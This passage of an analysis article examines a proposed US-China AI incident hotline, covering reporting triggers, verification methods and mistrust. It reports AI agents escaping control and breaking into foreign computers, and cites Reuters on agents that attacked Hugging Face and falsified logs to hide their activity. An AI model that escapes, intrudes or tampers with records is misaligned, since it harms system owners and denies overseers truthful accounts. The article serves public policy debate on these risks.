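The opposite problem is a call that the other country thinks is unnecessary. Suppose someone uses an American model to make a convincing fake video of a senior Chinese leader, and it spreads quickly. China's state security minister has warned of such a video, so Beijing might well report it. American officials would probably see it as a free speech matter and do nothing. After a few calls like this, they might not respond quickly to one about an escaped AI agent.

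The simplest remedy is to list specific events and set a deadline for each. If a rule required a call within 24 hours of finding an agent in the other country's computers, nobody would have to judge motives, harm or the degree of control. The rule would lead to more calls, some about trivial incidents. It also wouldn't cover the mistake about the cargo ship, in which a chatbot gave soldiers wrong information, so that would need its own entry on the list.

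Even a clear rule works only if companies tell their governments what has happened. Triolo says that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. The victim may not be able to supply the missing information. A hospital in Chengdu, for example, would know who to call in China, but probably not which American company had lost control of an agent.

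### Is agreement on narrow risks enough?

Supporters of a narrow agreement think it can work because it requires so little. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the two countries don't have to trust each other before setting up a notification system, only to accept that they share some vulnerabilities. Naming contacts and agreeing how to classify incidents would help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Events in September also showed that they can agree on this while they quarrel about other things, as Bessent proposed the system only 12 days after American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying models.

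More ambitious plans are unlikely to succeed. Chan thinks anything like an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, says September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. If they are right, insisting on a broad agreement would probably result in no agreement at all.

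Mistrust can undermine even a hotline, because the other side may not answer. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. An AI hotline has the added problem that an attacker could use it to lie. A government that had deliberately broken into a power station could call and blame an escaped agent. The other government would want records of what the agent did, but agents can tamper with them. Reuters reported that the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

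Some promises are easier to verify than others. If an American company's agent breaks into a computer in Chengdu, the Chinese can find out for themselves, so it would be risky for the company to stay silent. But an agent that escaped and stayed inside the United States might go unnoticed abroad. The military promise is even harder to check, because the difference between a weapon that acts alone and one that waits for approval may be a few lines of software. Even when approval is required, an officer who has five seconds to give it has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what the machine recommends.

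Better methods of verification might help. Bucknall and colleagues discuss ways to confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model without revealing anything else about the model. Their precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with cameras of an agreed resolution. Research on equivalent methods for AI is at an early stage. Inspectors in a data centre might see its security systems as well as its chips, and a country that helped design a verification method could hide a flaw in it and cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

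A narrow agreement also does little to limit competition. Bessent wants to cooperate with China on safety, but he also says that keeping America's lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage. He also notes that the plan leaves out the private sector, although companies will usually be the first to know about an incident.

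Whether narrow agreement is enough therefore depends on the danger. It could do much to prevent a war over an accident, because each government mainly needs prompt, believable information. It would do much less about a race in which companies release or use systems they can't control, since a warning comes after the system has escaped. Preventing that would take common requirements before release, or a slowdown that each country could verify, but many people in China distrust American proposals to pace AI development.

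The United States and China can each make their own companies safer without waiting for the other. Sam Bresnick of CSET thinks the most realistic goal for now is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. For example, a federal law requiring American developers to report escaped agents would be useful even if China never responded, and without one the US government might have nothing to tell China.
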